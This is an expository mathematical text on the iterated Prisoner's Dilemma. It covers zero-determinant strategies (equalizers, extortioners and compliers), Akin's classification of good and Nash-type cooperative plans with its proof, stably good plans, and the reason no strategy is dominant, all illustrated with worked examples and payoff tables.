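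Hilbe and colleagues took the method from the 1997 article on equalizers, where the same kind of cancellation between neighbouring rounds fixes Y's payoff. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, call the result Akin's Lemma, although Akin credits Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

Press and Dyson used a longer proof. When both players use Markov plans, the limit distribution satisfies vM = v, so v has zero dot product with every column of M − I, where I is the identity matrix. The first two columns of M − I add up to the Press–Dyson vector p̃, because the chances of cc and cd together make up X's chance of cooperating. Press and Dyson used this to write the dot product of v with any vector f of four numbers as the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. One column of the matrix is p̃, another depends only on Y's plan, and another is f. A determinant is zero if two of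 its columns are proportional, so X can make the dot product zero by choosing a plan whose vector p̃ is proportional to f, hence the name "zero-determinant". Their formula needs a unique stationary distribution, which two TFT players, for example, don't have, while the telescoping proof covers that case too.

### From outcomes to payoffs

The payoffs of the two players in the four outcomes are (3,0,5,1) for X and (3,5,0,1) for Y. Suppose X chooses her plan so that, for some numbers α, β and γ,

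p̃ = α·(3,0,5,1) + β·(3,5,0,1) + γ·(1,1,1,1).

Multiply both sides by v. The left side is zero. On the right, the products with the payoff vectors are the two long-run averages, and the product with (1,1,1,1) is 1, because the shares sum to 1. The result is

α·s_X + β·s_Y + γ = 0.

X forces a linear relation between the two payoffs. Y can still influence both payoffs, but the pair always stays on this line. Strategies whose vectors have this form are called zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

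Most strategies are not ZD strategies, because p̃ has four entries and there are only three numbers to choose. Wang and Lin point out that with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a ZD strategy must satisfy 3p1 − 2p2 − 2p3 + p4 = 1. TFT does, since 3 − 2 = 1. The left side is 3 for Grim, 4 for WSLS and 2/3 for the usual generous TFT, (1,1/3,1,1/3), so none of these is a ZD strategy with those payoffs. The condition is different in the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Hilbe and colleagues found that it is p1 + p4 = p2 + p3 there. Every strategy of the form (1,x,1,x) satisfies this, so generous TFT is a ZD strategy in the donation game.

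Akin extended the equation to all Markov plans by adding one more vector, (0,1,1,0), which brings in the share of rounds in which exactly one player defects. For WSLS his version works out as

3·s_X + 7·s_Y + 15·(v2+v3) = 30.

Mutual cooperation satisfies this equation, since 9 + 21 = 30. The match with AllD also satisfies it. There a WSLS player averages 0.5, her opponent averages 3, and half the rounds are cd, so the sum is 1.5 + 21 + 7.5 = 30. Because of the extra cd term, the possible pairs of payoffs against a WSLS player fill an area rather than a line.

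### Anchor and slope

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, describe each line by two numbers, a baseline payoff and a slope. With K for the baseline, or anchor, and m for the slope, the relation is

s_Y − K = m·(s_X − K).

The slope of the line is the change in Y's payoff for each point X gains. The anchor, K, is the payoff at which the line crosses the diagonal, where both players get the same. If both players use ZD plans with the same anchor, each gets K, unless both slopes are 1 or both are −1.

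Substituting the payoffs gives the plans that force such a line, with a positive scale factor φ:

- p1 = 1 − φ·(1−m)·(3−K)
- p2 = 1 − φ·(5 − K + m·K)
- p3 = φ·(K + m·(5−K))
- p4 = φ·(1−m)·(K−1)

For slopes of at least 0 and less than 1, p1 ≤ 1 requires K ≤ 3, and p4 ≥ 0 requires K ≥ 1. The anchor K must therefore lie between P and R, and any K in that range works if φ is small enough. The factor φ does not affect the line, but when φ is small, X reacts weakly to each outcome, so the averages take longer to settle onto the line.

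| Kind | Anchor K | Slope m | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | anywhere from 1 to 3 | 0 | s_Y = K |
| Extortionate | 1 | between 0 and 1 | s_X − 1 = (1/m)·(s_Y − 1) |
| Complier | 3 | between 0 and 1 | 3 − s_X = (1/m)·(3 − s_Y) |
| TFT and its mixtures with Repeat | any | 1 | s_X = s_Y |

Some linear payoff relations have a negative slope. For example, if X always cooperates (AllC) and Y cooperates in a share q of rounds, X averages 3q and Y averages 5 − 2q, so Y gains 2 points for every 3 that X loses. AllC is not a ZD strategy at these payoffs, but Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen include it in a wider set of Markov strategies that force a linear relation.

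An equalizer has slope 0. Setting K = 2 and φ = 1/4 gives (3/4,1/4,1/2,1/4), the strategy that holds every opponent's average payoff to 2. Setting K = 3 and φ = 1/3 gives (1,1/3,1,2/3), which guarantees Y an average of 3. If Y always defects, he still gets 3 and X gets 0.5. Press suggested on Edge that two players could make a treaty using these strategies. Each would set the other's payoff to 3, and could lower it for a while if his own payoff fell. Neither could gain by secretly defecting, since neither controls his own payoff.

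X can't use a ZD plan to fix her own payoff. To do so she would need a vector of the form α·(3,0,5,1) + γ·(1,1,1,1), whose entries are 3α+γ, γ, 5α+γ and α+γ. The first two entries can't be positive and the last two can't be negative. Since γ can't be positive and α+γ can't be negative, α is at least 0. If α were positive, 3α+γ would be larger than α+γ and therefore positive, which isn't allowed. So α is 0, every entry equals γ, and γ must be 0 too. The plan is then Repeat, which doesn't enforce any relation between the payoffs.

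### An extortionate plan

An extortionate player anchors the line at P and takes a fixed larger share of everything above it. Press and Dyson's example has an extortion factor of 3, which means a slope of 1/3, so X's gain above 1 is always three times Y's. With K = 1 and m = 1/3 the formulas become

p = (1 − 4φ/3, 1 − 13φ/3, 7φ/3, 0).

The second entry limits φ to at most 3/13. Half of that, 3/26, gives the plan (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), or roughly (0.85, 0.5, 0.27, 0). All four entries lie between 0 and 1, and the ZD test gives 33/13 − 1 − 7/13 + 0 = 1, as required.

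If Y always cooperates, only cc and dc occur in the long run. X stops cooperating with probability 2/13 after cc and starts again with probability 7/26 after dc, so cc occurs in 7/11 of rounds and dc in 4/11. X averages 41/11, about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, about 1.91. X's gain above 1 is 2.73, three times Y's gain of 0.91. If Y instead alternates between cooperation and defection, X averages 2.62 and Y 1.54, so X's gain is again three times Y's. If Y always defects, both get 1.

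Y does best against this plan by always cooperating, although X then gets almost twice as much as he does. Whether he should accept this depends on whether X might change her plan. X also can't raise the factor without limit, because Y's gain from cooperating shrinks toward zero. At a factor of 5, the best payoffs are 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. As the factor grows, they approach 4⅓ and 1, a corner of the region in the folk theorem where Y gains nothing by cooperating.

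An extortionate player never averages less than her opponent. This is what Press and Dyson meant by "dominate" in their title, and it is different from having a dominant strategy. Wang and Lin worked out exactly which Markov plans have this property, which they call invincible. The conditions are p4 = 0, p2 + p3 ≤ 1 and p2 < 1. The zero product shows quickly why they suffice. With p4 = 0 it becomes

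(1−p2)·v2 = p3·v3 − (1−p1)·v1 ≤ p3·v3 ≤ (1−p2)·v3.

Dividing by 1 − p2 gives v2 ≤ v3, so X is exploited no more often than Y and her average payoff is at least as high. TFT and Grim also meet the conditions, so a player can be invincible without being extortionate.

Two extortionate players do badly against each other. If each enforces a gain above 1 that is three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so both players average 1.

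### A complier

A complier anchors the line at R instead, and its user bears the larger share of any loss. Press and Dyson's paper did not discuss these strategies. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, biologists at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed them out in an accompanying commentary. Stewart and Plotkin later called them generous ZD strategies in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). The name "complier" comes from Hilbe and colleagues.

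With K = 3 and m = 1/2, X's shortfall from 3 is twice Y's, and the formulas become

p = (1, 1 − 7φ/2, 4φ, φ).

The third entry limits φ to 1/4, which gives (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). All the entries are probabilities, and the test gives 3 − 1/4 − 2 + 1/4 = 1. Shulman (2012) derived the same plan in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The table compares this plan with the extortionate one and with (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4), which differs from the complier only in its second entry.

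| Y's behaviour | Against the extortionate plan (X, Y) | Against the complier (X, Y) | Against (1,1/4,1,1/4) (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| alternates | 2.62, 1.54 | 2.38, 2.69 | 2.25, 2.88 |
| always defects | 1, 1 | 0.78, 1.89 | 0.75, 2 |

Against the complier, X's shortfalls are 0, 0.625 and 2.222 (before rounding), and Y's are half as large. Against (1,1/4,1,1/4), the three payoff pairs don't lie on a line, although Y's payoff is at most 3 in each.

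Y can't average more than 3 against the complier, because X would then also average more than 3 and their payoffs would sum to more than the maximum of 6. If Y averages exactly 3, so does X.

Stewart and Plotkin tried both kinds of strategy in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. According to Shulman, a strategy with an extortion factor of 2 came second to last in total points but second only to AllD in matches won. A complier with the same factor scored about one percentage point more than generous TFT, which scored about five points more than TFT. Shulman thought one tournament was not enough to show that ZD strategies have a real advantage over TFT.

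In a game of finite length, these relations are only approximate. For the extortionate plan above, the expected average gains after n rounds differ from the 3-to-1 relation by at most 26/n, which is 0.026 after a thousand rounds. With discounting, the relation also depends on X's first move.

### Does a longer memory help?

Press and Dyson argued that an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage over a player who uses a Markov plan. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, some Markov plan would have given each player the same long-run payoff as that strategy did.

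Suppose X uses (1,1/4,1,1/4) and Y repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect, which requires Y to remember his last two moves. X cooperates with probability 1/4 in the round after Y's defection and with certainty in the other two rounds. The shares of cc, cd, dc and dd are therefore 5/12, 1/3, 1/4 and 0, so X averages 2.5 and Y averages 2.92.

Y always cooperates after cd and dc. The outcome cc can occur in either of his two cooperative rounds, with probability 1/4 in the first and with certainty in the second, and he cooperates again only after the first. He therefore cooperates after (1/4)/(5/4) = 1/5 of cc outcomes. A Y player who cooperates with probability 1/5 after cc and always after cd and dc needs only one round of memory. If he starts by cooperating, he produces the same shares against X and earns the same 2.92, although his moves come in a different order.

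The general proof does the same for any strategy Y uses. X's next move depends only on the last outcome, so to X, the effect of Y's older memories is no different from randomness. Replacing Y's behaviour after each outcome with its average therefore leaves the long-run share of each outcome unchanged. Press and Dyson showed that this also works if Y changes his plan every round. The game theorist Drew Fudenberg told them that the result wasn't very surprising, because in a purely repeated game a player's only reason to consider the past is that the opponent does.

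The Markov substitute works only against the plan it was made for. Against AllC, for example, Y's three-round cycle earns (3+3+5)/3 = 3.67, whereas the substitute earns 3.89. Wang and Lin use the substitute correctly to conclude that a plan which never loses to a Markov opponent never loses to anyone, because the plan stays the same throughout their argument. But they also write that one need only consider memory-one strategies, which doesn't follow if a player meets several opponents or doesn't know which plan the opponent is using.

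A player needs a record of more than one round to learn the opponent's plan. Before Y can choose a good reply, he has to estimate X's four probabilities by counting what she did after each outcome. The claim also fails if X changes her plan in response to what Y does, because she is then no longer playing a Markov strategy. Press and Dyson acknowledged that this case is less clear-cut and advised X to change her plan only slowly.

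In a population, a strategy's success also depends on how its users do against one another. A player with a long memory may recognise a copy of himself and treat it differently from other opponents, and a single Markov plan may not reproduce his results in both cases. *The Art of War*, a study of longer-memory strategies in populations, reports Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze's earlier finding that ZD strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players can identify their opponents. Stewart and Plotkin have the same reservation about applying the memory result to populations, so they checked separately that their results on generous strategies hold against opponents with any length of memory.

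## The strategies that secure cooperation, classified in 2013

Akin's classification consists of two inequalities in the payoffs and a plan's four probabilities. Checking them by hand shows whether a player using the plan can hold every opponent to the payoff of mutual cooperation. The proof uses little more than the 2012 result that the Press–Dyson vector has zero dot product with every limit distribution.

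### Nash-type and good plans

Suppose X uses an agreeable plan, one with p1 = 1. Akin sets two standards for such a plan:

- The plan is of Nash type if Y can never average more than R against it.
- The plan is good if, in addition, Y can average R only when X averages R too.

Both standards apply to every strategy Y might use, however long his memory, and to every limit distribution that can result. If two players use agreeable plans and start by cooperating, both get R, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when both plans are of Nash type.

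The plan has to be agreeable because otherwise AllD would pass, since no opponent ever reaches R against it.

WSLS shows why the difference between the two standards matters. A WSLS player defects after her opponent exploits her and cooperates again after mutual defection. Suppose X plays WSLS and Y interrupts a run of mutual cooperation by defecting twice in a row. Y gets 5 and then 1, the same total as if he had cooperated. X gets 0 and then 1, which is 5 points less than if Y had cooperated. By varying how often he does this, Y can push X's average anywhere between 3 and 0.5 while his own stays at 3.

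WSLS is therefore of Nash type at these payoffs but not good. Y has no reason to leave mutual cooperation, or to return to it after leaving. Against a good plan Y does have a reason to return, because any play that leaves X below R also leaves Y below R.

### The theorem

Let X's plan be agreeable and different from Repeat. It is of Nash type if and only if

p3·(T−R)/(R−S) ≤ 1−p2 and p4·(T−R)/(R−P) ≤ 1−p2.

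It is good if and only if both inequalities are strict.

Here 1−p2 is the probability that X retaliates after Y exploits her, while p3 and p4 are the probabilities that she resumes cooperating after a round in which she defected. The more likely she is to resume cooperating, the more likely she must be to retaliate.

The condition on p3 is milder. Its coefficient, (T−R)/(R−S), is always below 1 because 2R > T+S, so a player who always retaliates meets the condition whatever her p3. The coefficient of p4 has no upper limit. If P were 2.9 instead of 1, it would be 2/0.1 = 20, and even a player who always retaliated could cooperate after at most one in twenty mutual defections.

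With the conventional payoffs the coefficients are 2/3 and 1, and the conditions become

(2/3)·p3 ≤ 1−p2 and p4 ≤ 1−p2.

For the plan (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), the left sides are 0.467 and 0.4, both below 0.5, so the plan is good and no reply of any kind earns Y more than 3. The plan (1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4) is not good, because the left side of the condition on p3 is 0.533, which is more than 0.5.

### The proof

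The proof compares Y's average with R and then uses X's plan to work out how often Y can exploit her.

1. The four shares sum to 1, so Y's distance from R is s_Y − R = (T−R)·v2 − (R−S)·v3 − (R−P)·v4. Y gains on mutual cooperation only in cd rounds, where he exploits X.
2. Since p1 = 1, the zero product reduces to (1−p2)·v2 = p3·v3 + p4·v4. This fixes the share of cd rounds in terms of the shares of dc and dd.
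3. Suppose p2 < 1. Multiply the equation in step 1 by 1−p2 and replace (1−p2)·v2 using step 2. The result is (1−p2)·(s_Y − R) = A·v3 + B·v4, where A = (T−R)·p3 − (R−S)·(1−p2) and B = (T−R)·p4 − (R−P)·(1−p2).
4. The condition on p3 is the same as A ≤ 0, and the condition on p4 is the same as B ≤ 0. If both hold, the right side can't be positive, so Y can't average more than R and the plan is of Nash type.
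5. If A and B are both negative, Y averages R only when v3 and v4 are zero. Step 2 then makes v2 zero as well, which leaves v1 = 1 and R for each player. The plan is good.
6. If B ≥ 0, Y can use AllD. After the first round only cd and dd occur, so v1 and v3 are zero, and by step 2 v4 can't be zero too. Y therefore averages exactly R if B = 0 and more than R if B > 0. X averages less than R in both cases.
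7. If A ≥ 0, Y can use (0,1,1,1), which means defecting after mutual cooperation and cooperating after everything else. He then defects only in rounds when X is sure to cooperate, so dd never occurs after the first round and v4 is zero. If v3 were zero too, step 2 would leave only cc, but Y leaves cc as soon as he reaches it. So v3 is positive, and Y averages exactly R if A = 0 and more than R if A > 0. X again averages less than R.
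8. If p2 = 1, X never retaliates. When she cooperates in round one and Y always defects, he gets T for ever, so the plan is not of Nash type. The inequalities agree, because with p2 = 1 they would force p3 and p4 to be zero, and that plan is Repeat.

Repeat needs its own exception because it satisfies both inequalities, with 0 on each side, and yet leaves X open to permanent exploitation.

Because the zero product holds against any strategy, so does the guarantee in steps 4 and 5.

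The equation in step 3 also gives Y's exact loss. For (1,1/4,1,1/4), A is −1/4 and B is −1, so

s_Y = 3 − (1/3)·v3 − (4/3)·v4.

Y falls short of 3 by a third of a point for each dc round and by four thirds for each dd round. If he alternates between cooperation and defection, 3/8 of the rounds are dc and none are dd, so the formula gives 2.875. If he always defects, 3/4 of the rounds are dd, so it gives 2. Both values match direct calculations from the Markov chain.

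### Why two replies are enough

Every Markov plan has a best reply that is a deterministic Markov plan, so checking the sixteen deterministic plans would be enough in any case. The proof needs only two of them, AllD and (0,1,1,1). Tracking the points Y wins and loses each time he provokes X shows why.

While X is cooperating, Y gains T−R each time he defects. She responds to each defection by retaliating with probability 1−p2, so he can expect to exploit her 1/(1−p2) times before she retaliates, for an expected gain of (T−R)/(1−p2).

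Once X has started to defect, Y can get her back to cooperation in two ways. If he cooperates while she defects, he loses R−S per round and she returns with probability p3, so his expected total loss is (R−S)/p3. If he also defects, he loses only R−P per round but she returns with probability p4, so his expected total loss is (R−P)/p4. Switching between the two gives an expected loss in between. Y therefore benefits overall exactly when his gain exceeds the smaller of the two losses, and comparing the gain with each loss gives the two inequalities of the theorem.

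A player using AllD always pays the price of mutual defection, and one using (0,1,1,1) always pays by letting X exploit him. Akin credits Christian Hilbe with stating the result in terms of these replies. For an agreeable plan with p2 below 1:

- If the plan is good, Y averages less than R with any Markov plan that is not agreeable.
- If the plan is not good, at least one of the two replies gives Y at least R and X less than R.
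- If the plan is not of Nash type, at least one of them gives Y more than R and X less than R.

Testing a strategy against a single reply is not enough. Against (1,0.4,1,0.4), AllD averages only 2.6, which makes the strategy look safe, but (0,1,1,1) averages 3.08, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. For WSLS, only AllD can be used to find the limit, because a player using (0,1,1,1) ends up cooperating forever while X defects forever, and gets 0.

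The two replies show whether Y can average more than R, but neither has to be his best reply. For example, if X plays (1,0.9,1,0), a version of TFT that retaliates only one time in ten, AllD averages 1 because play ends in permanent mutual defection, and (0,1,1,1) averages 3.81. Y does better with (0,0,0,1), which averages 4.25 by defecting until X defects too, then cooperating once to bring her back to cooperation.

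### The conventional payoffs

The table applies the theorem to plans discussed so far. The two columns before the last give Y's long-run average payoff when he uses AllD or (0,1,1,1) and X starts by cooperating.

| X's plan | (2/3)·p3 and 1−p2 | p4 and 1−p2 | Y with AllD | Y with (0,1,1,1) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim (1,0,0,0) | 0 < 1 | 0 < 1 | 1 | 0 | good |
| TFT (1,0,1,0) | 0.67 < 1 | 0 < 1 | 1 | 2.67 | good |
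| (1,1/4,1,1/4) | 0.67 < 0.75 | 0.25 < 0.75 | 2 | 2.91 | good |
| Complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) | 0.67 < 0.88 | 0.25 < 0.88 | 1.89 | 2.78 | good |
| Generous TFT (1,1/3,1,1/3) | 0.67 = 0.67 | 0.33 < 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 | Nash type only |
| WSLS (1,0,0,1) | 0 < 1 | 1 = 1 | 3 | 0 | Nash type only |
| Equalizer (1,1/3,1,2/3) | 0.67 = 0.67 | 0.67 = 0.67 | 3 | 3 | Nash type only |
| (1,1/2,1,1/2) | 0.67 > 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | neither |
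| AllC (1,1,1,1) | 0.67 > 0 | 1 > 0 | 5 | 4 | neither |
| Repeat (1,1,0,0) | 0 = 0 | 0 = 0 | 5 | 4 | neither (the exception) |

For plans of the form (1,x,1,x), the conditions become x ≤ 1/3 and x ≤ 1/2. The older argument for generous TFT gave the same two limits on generosity. The theorem shows that no cleverer reply can beat a player who respects both, which the older argument left open.

WSLS and generous TFT lie on the boundary for different reasons. For WSLS, the condition on p4 holds with equality, so a Y who always defects still averages 3, while X averages 0.5. In general, WSLS is good if T+P < 2R and is not even of Nash type if T+P > 2R.

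Against generous TFT at 1/3, Y can use (0,1,1,1) instead. From cc, play always moves to cd. From cd it moves back to cc with probability 1/3, when X overlooks the defection, and to dc with probability 2/3. From dc it always returns to cc. The long-run shares are (3/8, 3/8, 1/4, 0), so

- X averages 3·(3/8) + 0·(3/8) + 5·(1/4) = 2.375
- Y averages 3·(3/8) + 5·(3/8) + 0·(1/4) = 3.

Y again loses nothing by lowering X's average by 0.625 points a round. By the equation in the proof, Y's average against generous TFT is 3 − v4, so he loses points only from rounds of mutual defection. Against WSLS his average is 3 − 3·v3, so he loses points only from rounds in which X exploits him. Against the equalizer both terms vanish, and he averages 3 whatever he does.

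The boundary between good and merely Nash-type plans is sharp, but a good plan close to it gives the opponent only a weak incentive to cooperate. If X lowers her generosity from 1/3 to 0.33, her plan becomes good, yet Y can still use (0,1,1,1) to push her average down to 2.378 while losing only 0.004 points a round himself. Against TFT, the same reply loses him a third of a point a round. A player who wants her opponent to lose noticeably by not cooperating should therefore stay well inside the boundary.

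A player using a good plan can average more than R even when cooperation fails. If X plays Grim and Y plays (0,1,1,1), for example, Y defects once, X defects in every later round, and Y keeps cooperating, so X averages 5 and Y averages 0. If X's plan is a complier, both players average less than R when cooperation fails, because the plan ties X's average to Y's.

### The shape of the set

Agreeable plans have three free probabilities, p2, p3 and p4, so they fill a cube. Each of the two inequalities cuts the cube along a plane. What remains is a convex solid, including its boundary, made up of the Nash-type plans and Repeat. Because the solid is convex, averaging the probabilities of any two plans in it gives another plan in it.

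With the conventional payoffs the solid has seven corners:

| Corner | Class |
|---|---|
| Grim (1,0,0,0) | good |
| TFT (1,0,1,0) | good |
| WSLS (1,0,0,1) | Nash type only |
| (1,0,1,1) | Nash type only |
| (1,1/3,1,0) | Nash type only |
| Equalizer (1,1/3,1,2/3) | Nash type only |
| Repeat (1,1,0,0) | neither |

The good strategies form the interior of the solid relative to the cube, so every agreeable strategy close enough to a good one is also good. Grim and TFT are corners of the solid, but they count as interior because only faces of the cube meet there. The average of two strategies that are of Nash type but not good can be good if they lie on different cutting planes. For example, the midpoint of WSLS and generous TFT is (1,1/6,1/2,2/3), which meets both conditions because 1/3 and 2/3 are less than 5/6.

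The solid takes up 23/54 of the cube, so about 43% of agreeable plans are good. Good plans are much more common among players who retaliate often. At p2 = 0, every agreeable plan with p4 below 1 is good, and as p2 approaches 1, the solid narrows to a point at Repeat.

Averaging a plan with Repeat doesn't change its class, because it multiplies 1−p2, p3 and p4 by the same factor and so scales both sides of each inequality equally. One part TFT to 99 parts Repeat gives (1, 0.99, 0.01, 0), which is good. If a player uses this plan, Y can exploit her a hundred times on average before she retaliates. He gains nothing in the long run, because he must then let her exploit him just as often or settle for mutual defection. This follows from measuring payoffs by long-run averages, and few players would want such a plan in a game that might end after fifty rounds.

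The ZD plans that force a line through (3,3) also fit neatly into the picture. With slope m and scale factor φ, they have the form

(1, 1 − φ·(2+3m), φ·(3+2m), 2φ·(1−m)).

With these entries, both of the theorem's conditions reduce to m ≥ 0. Compliers, with slopes between 0 and 1, are good, and so is TFT, with slope 1. Equalizers, with slope 0, are of Nash type but not good. With a negative slope, Y does better the worse X does. At m = −1/4 and φ = 1/4, the plan is (1, 0.6875, 0.625, 0.625), and if Y always defects against it, Y averages 3.67 while X averages 0.33.

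### The donation game

Much of the later literature uses the donation game, with its cost c and benefit b. Here T−R = c, R−S = b and R−P = b−c, so the Nash-type conditions become

p3 ≤ (b/c)·(1−p2) and p4 ≤ (b/c − 1)·(1−p2).

In the donation game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, only the ratio b/c matters. WSLS is of Nash type when b is at least 2c and good when b is more than 2c. For plans of the form (1,x,1,x), both conditions for Nash type give the same limit, x ≤ 1 − c/b. Generous TFT at that limit is therefore an equalizer and gives every opponent exactly b−c. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the two limits differ, and an opponent who always defects against generous TFT earns less than mutual cooperation would give.

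The solid grows with b/c. Good plans make up 71% of agreeable plans at b = 3c, 46% at b = 2c and 10% at b = 1.25c. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, used the size of such sets to explain what happens when payoffs evolve along with strategies. In one of their simulations, the benefit starts at 3 and the cost at 1, and the benefit rises by 1.25 for every rise of 1 in the cost. The payoff from mutual cooperation keeps rising, but b/c falls toward 1.25 and defectors take over the population.

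Stewart and Plotkin derived the conditions differently, from bounds on the sum and difference of the two players' payoffs. They sought "evolutionary robust" strategies, meaning that selection favours no rare mutant in a population that uses them. In a large population, this means that no mutant does better against the residents than the residents do against each other. They give strict inequalities as the exact condition and identify the resulting plans with Akin's good ones. But their definition also admits plans on the boundary, such as WSLS at the conventional payoffs, because a mutant there can equal the residents' payoff but not exceed it. The strict inequalities describe a smaller set, where a mutant that doesn't cooperate fully with the residents earns strictly less than the residents earn against each other.

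The same strategies work when players take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) studies a donation game in which each player sees the other's latest move before making his own. Without errors, it finds exactly the Nash-type conditions above. The conditions come from two replies, AllD and Anti-Tit-for-Tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. In the alternating game, an Anti-Tit-for-Tat player can answer X's retaliation with cooperation at once. When moves are simultaneous, he reacts one round late and defects while she is retaliating, so against generous TFT at 1/3 he averages 2.76 with the conventional payoffs, whereas (0,1,1,1) earns the full 3.

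For some games, AllD is the only reply that needs testing. Lesigang and colleagues study additive games, where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of the other's move. The donation game is additive, but the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 isn't, because T+S is 5 and R+P is 4. In an additive game, some constant action is always a best reply to a player who reacts only to her opponent's last move. Lesigang and colleagues use this result to classify the equilibria for any number of possible actions, with one class for each set of actions the players might end up using. In the two-action donation game, the class in which both players always cooperate consists of the strategies (1,x,1,x) with x ≤ 1 − c/b.

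These papers use different names for the same strategies. Park and colleagues call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with itself and forms a Nash equilibrium. This is Akin's Nash type, although they say that Akin calls such strategies good. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, use "partner" in the same sense. A reader needs to check whether the inequalities in a paper's definition of "partner" are strict.

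### Stably good plans

A good plan gives Y a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't always bring two players back to cooperation once they have left it. Two TFT players, for example, can get stuck alternating between cd and dc. Akin's 2015 paper, *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, lists sets of outcomes that play can't leave. With X's plan p and Y's plan q, each written with its user's own move first, these include:

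| Outcomes (X's move first) | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dc and dd | p3 = p4 = 0 | X uses Grim |
| cd and dd | q3 = q4 = 0 | Y uses Grim |
| dd alone | p4 = q4 = 0 | both use TFT |
| cd and dc | p2 = q2 = 0 and p3 = q3 = 1 | both use TFT |

X can remove most of these traps by herself. Akin calls a plan stably good if it is good and p2, p3 and p4 are all positive. A player using such a plan has some chance of cooperating after any outcome. The plan (1,1/4,1,1/4) and the complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) are stably good, but Grim and TFT are not.

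X can remove every trap in the table except the one where Y never cooperates again after defecting. Akin calls such a plan by Y unforgiving, and a plan with q3 + q4 > 0 forgiving. By his convergence theorem, if X uses a stably good plan and Y uses a Markov plan, play reaches permanent mutual cooperation from every starting point if and only if Y's plan is agreeable and forgiving.

To prove this, we have to show that play can reach mutual cooperation from each of the other three outcomes. It then stays there because both plans are agreeable.

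Suppose first that q3 is positive, so Y sometimes cooperates after exploiting X. Since p2 is also positive, both players may cooperate in the round after cd. From dc or dd, X may cooperate, so the next state is cc or cd, and cd can lead to cc.

Now suppose that q3 is zero. Y's plan is forgiving, so q4 must be positive, and both players may cooperate after dd. After cd, Y defects again, and X defects with positive probability because every good plan has p2 below 1. Play can therefore move from cd to dd, and from there to cc. After dc, X may cooperate, which moves play to cc or cd.

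In both cases every outcome has some chance of leading to cc within a few rounds, so play reaches cc with probability 1. Conversely, if Y's plan isn't agreeable, he sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, so cooperation can't be permanent. If his plan is unforgiving, play that reaches cd or dd never leaves those two outcomes.

A stably good player X will end up cooperating permanently with a player Y who uses AllC, TFT or WSLS, because all three are agreeable and forgiving. Y's plan doesn't need to be good, or even of Nash type. One stably good player is also enough to break the alternation between cd and dc that can occur when both players use TFT. If X switches from TFT to (1,1/4,1,1/4) while Y stays with TFT, play moves from cd to cc with probability 1/4. Otherwise it moves to dc and then back to cd, where there is again a 1/4 chance of moving to cc.

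If Y uses Grim and defects once by accident, he never cooperates again, even though X keeps offering him the chance. From then on he does no better than a player using AllD, although he could raise his average to 3 by cooperating again.

The requirement that p3 be positive matters when Y is very forgiving. The plan (1,1/4,0,1/4) is good, but if X uses it and accidentally defects against AllC, she never stops defecting, because she defects after every dc round and Y always cooperates. X then gets 5 in every round and Y gets 0.

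The player does return to cooperation with an opponent who retaliates some of the time. In *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2017) calls an agreeable plan generous if p2 lies strictly between 0 and 1 and p4 is positive, with no condition on p3. He shows that two players with generous plans always end up cooperating permanently, whatever happened before. He reserves the word "good" there for generous plans that also satisfy the two strict inequalities, so TFT and Grim are good in the 2013 sense used here but not in the 2017 sense.

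## Why none of them is dominant

A good strategy is a best reply whenever the opponent also starts by cooperating and uses a plan of Nash type. A dominant strategy would have to be a best reply to every possible opponent, including AllC and AllD. No strategy in the repeated game meets that standard, however long its memory, and considering just two opponents is enough to prove this.

### Two opponents who look the same

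If X always cooperates, Y does best by defecting in a share of rounds that tends to one, which gives him an average of 5. If X instead uses Grim and starts by cooperating, Y does best by never defecting, because after one defection he can average at most 1.

AllC and Grim make the same moves until Y defects, so Y can't tell which he faces without defecting. If he faces Grim, a single defection makes Grim defect forever, which keeps Y's long-run average below 3. A strategy that is best against Grim therefore never defects against a steady cooperator, and it earns 3 against AllC when always defecting would earn 5.

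Randomizing doesn't avoid this problem. Let ε be the probability that Y ever defects against an opponent who has always cooperated so far. Y averages at most 3·(1−ε) + 1·ε = 3 − 2ε against Grim and at most 3·(1−ε) + 5·ε = 3 + 2ε against AllC. He therefore falls short of the best reply by at least 2ε against Grim and at least 2 − 2ε against AllC. These shortfalls add up to at least 2, so against one of the two opponents he falls short by at least one point per round. For general payoffs, the shortfalls are at least (R−P)·ε and (T−R)·(1−ε), which can't both be zero.

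Wang and Lin say it is easy to see that no strategy is best against all others, and credit the point to a 1981 paper by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton.

### What good strategies give up

The table gives X's long-run average payoff with four strategies against four opponents. The extortioner uses the plan (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which makes its gain above 1 three times the opponent's. Everyone starts by cooperating except the AllD players.

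| X's strategy | against AllC | against AllD | against Grim | against the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AllC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.91 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Complier (1,1/8,1,1/4) | 3 | 0.78 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Best possible | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.91 |

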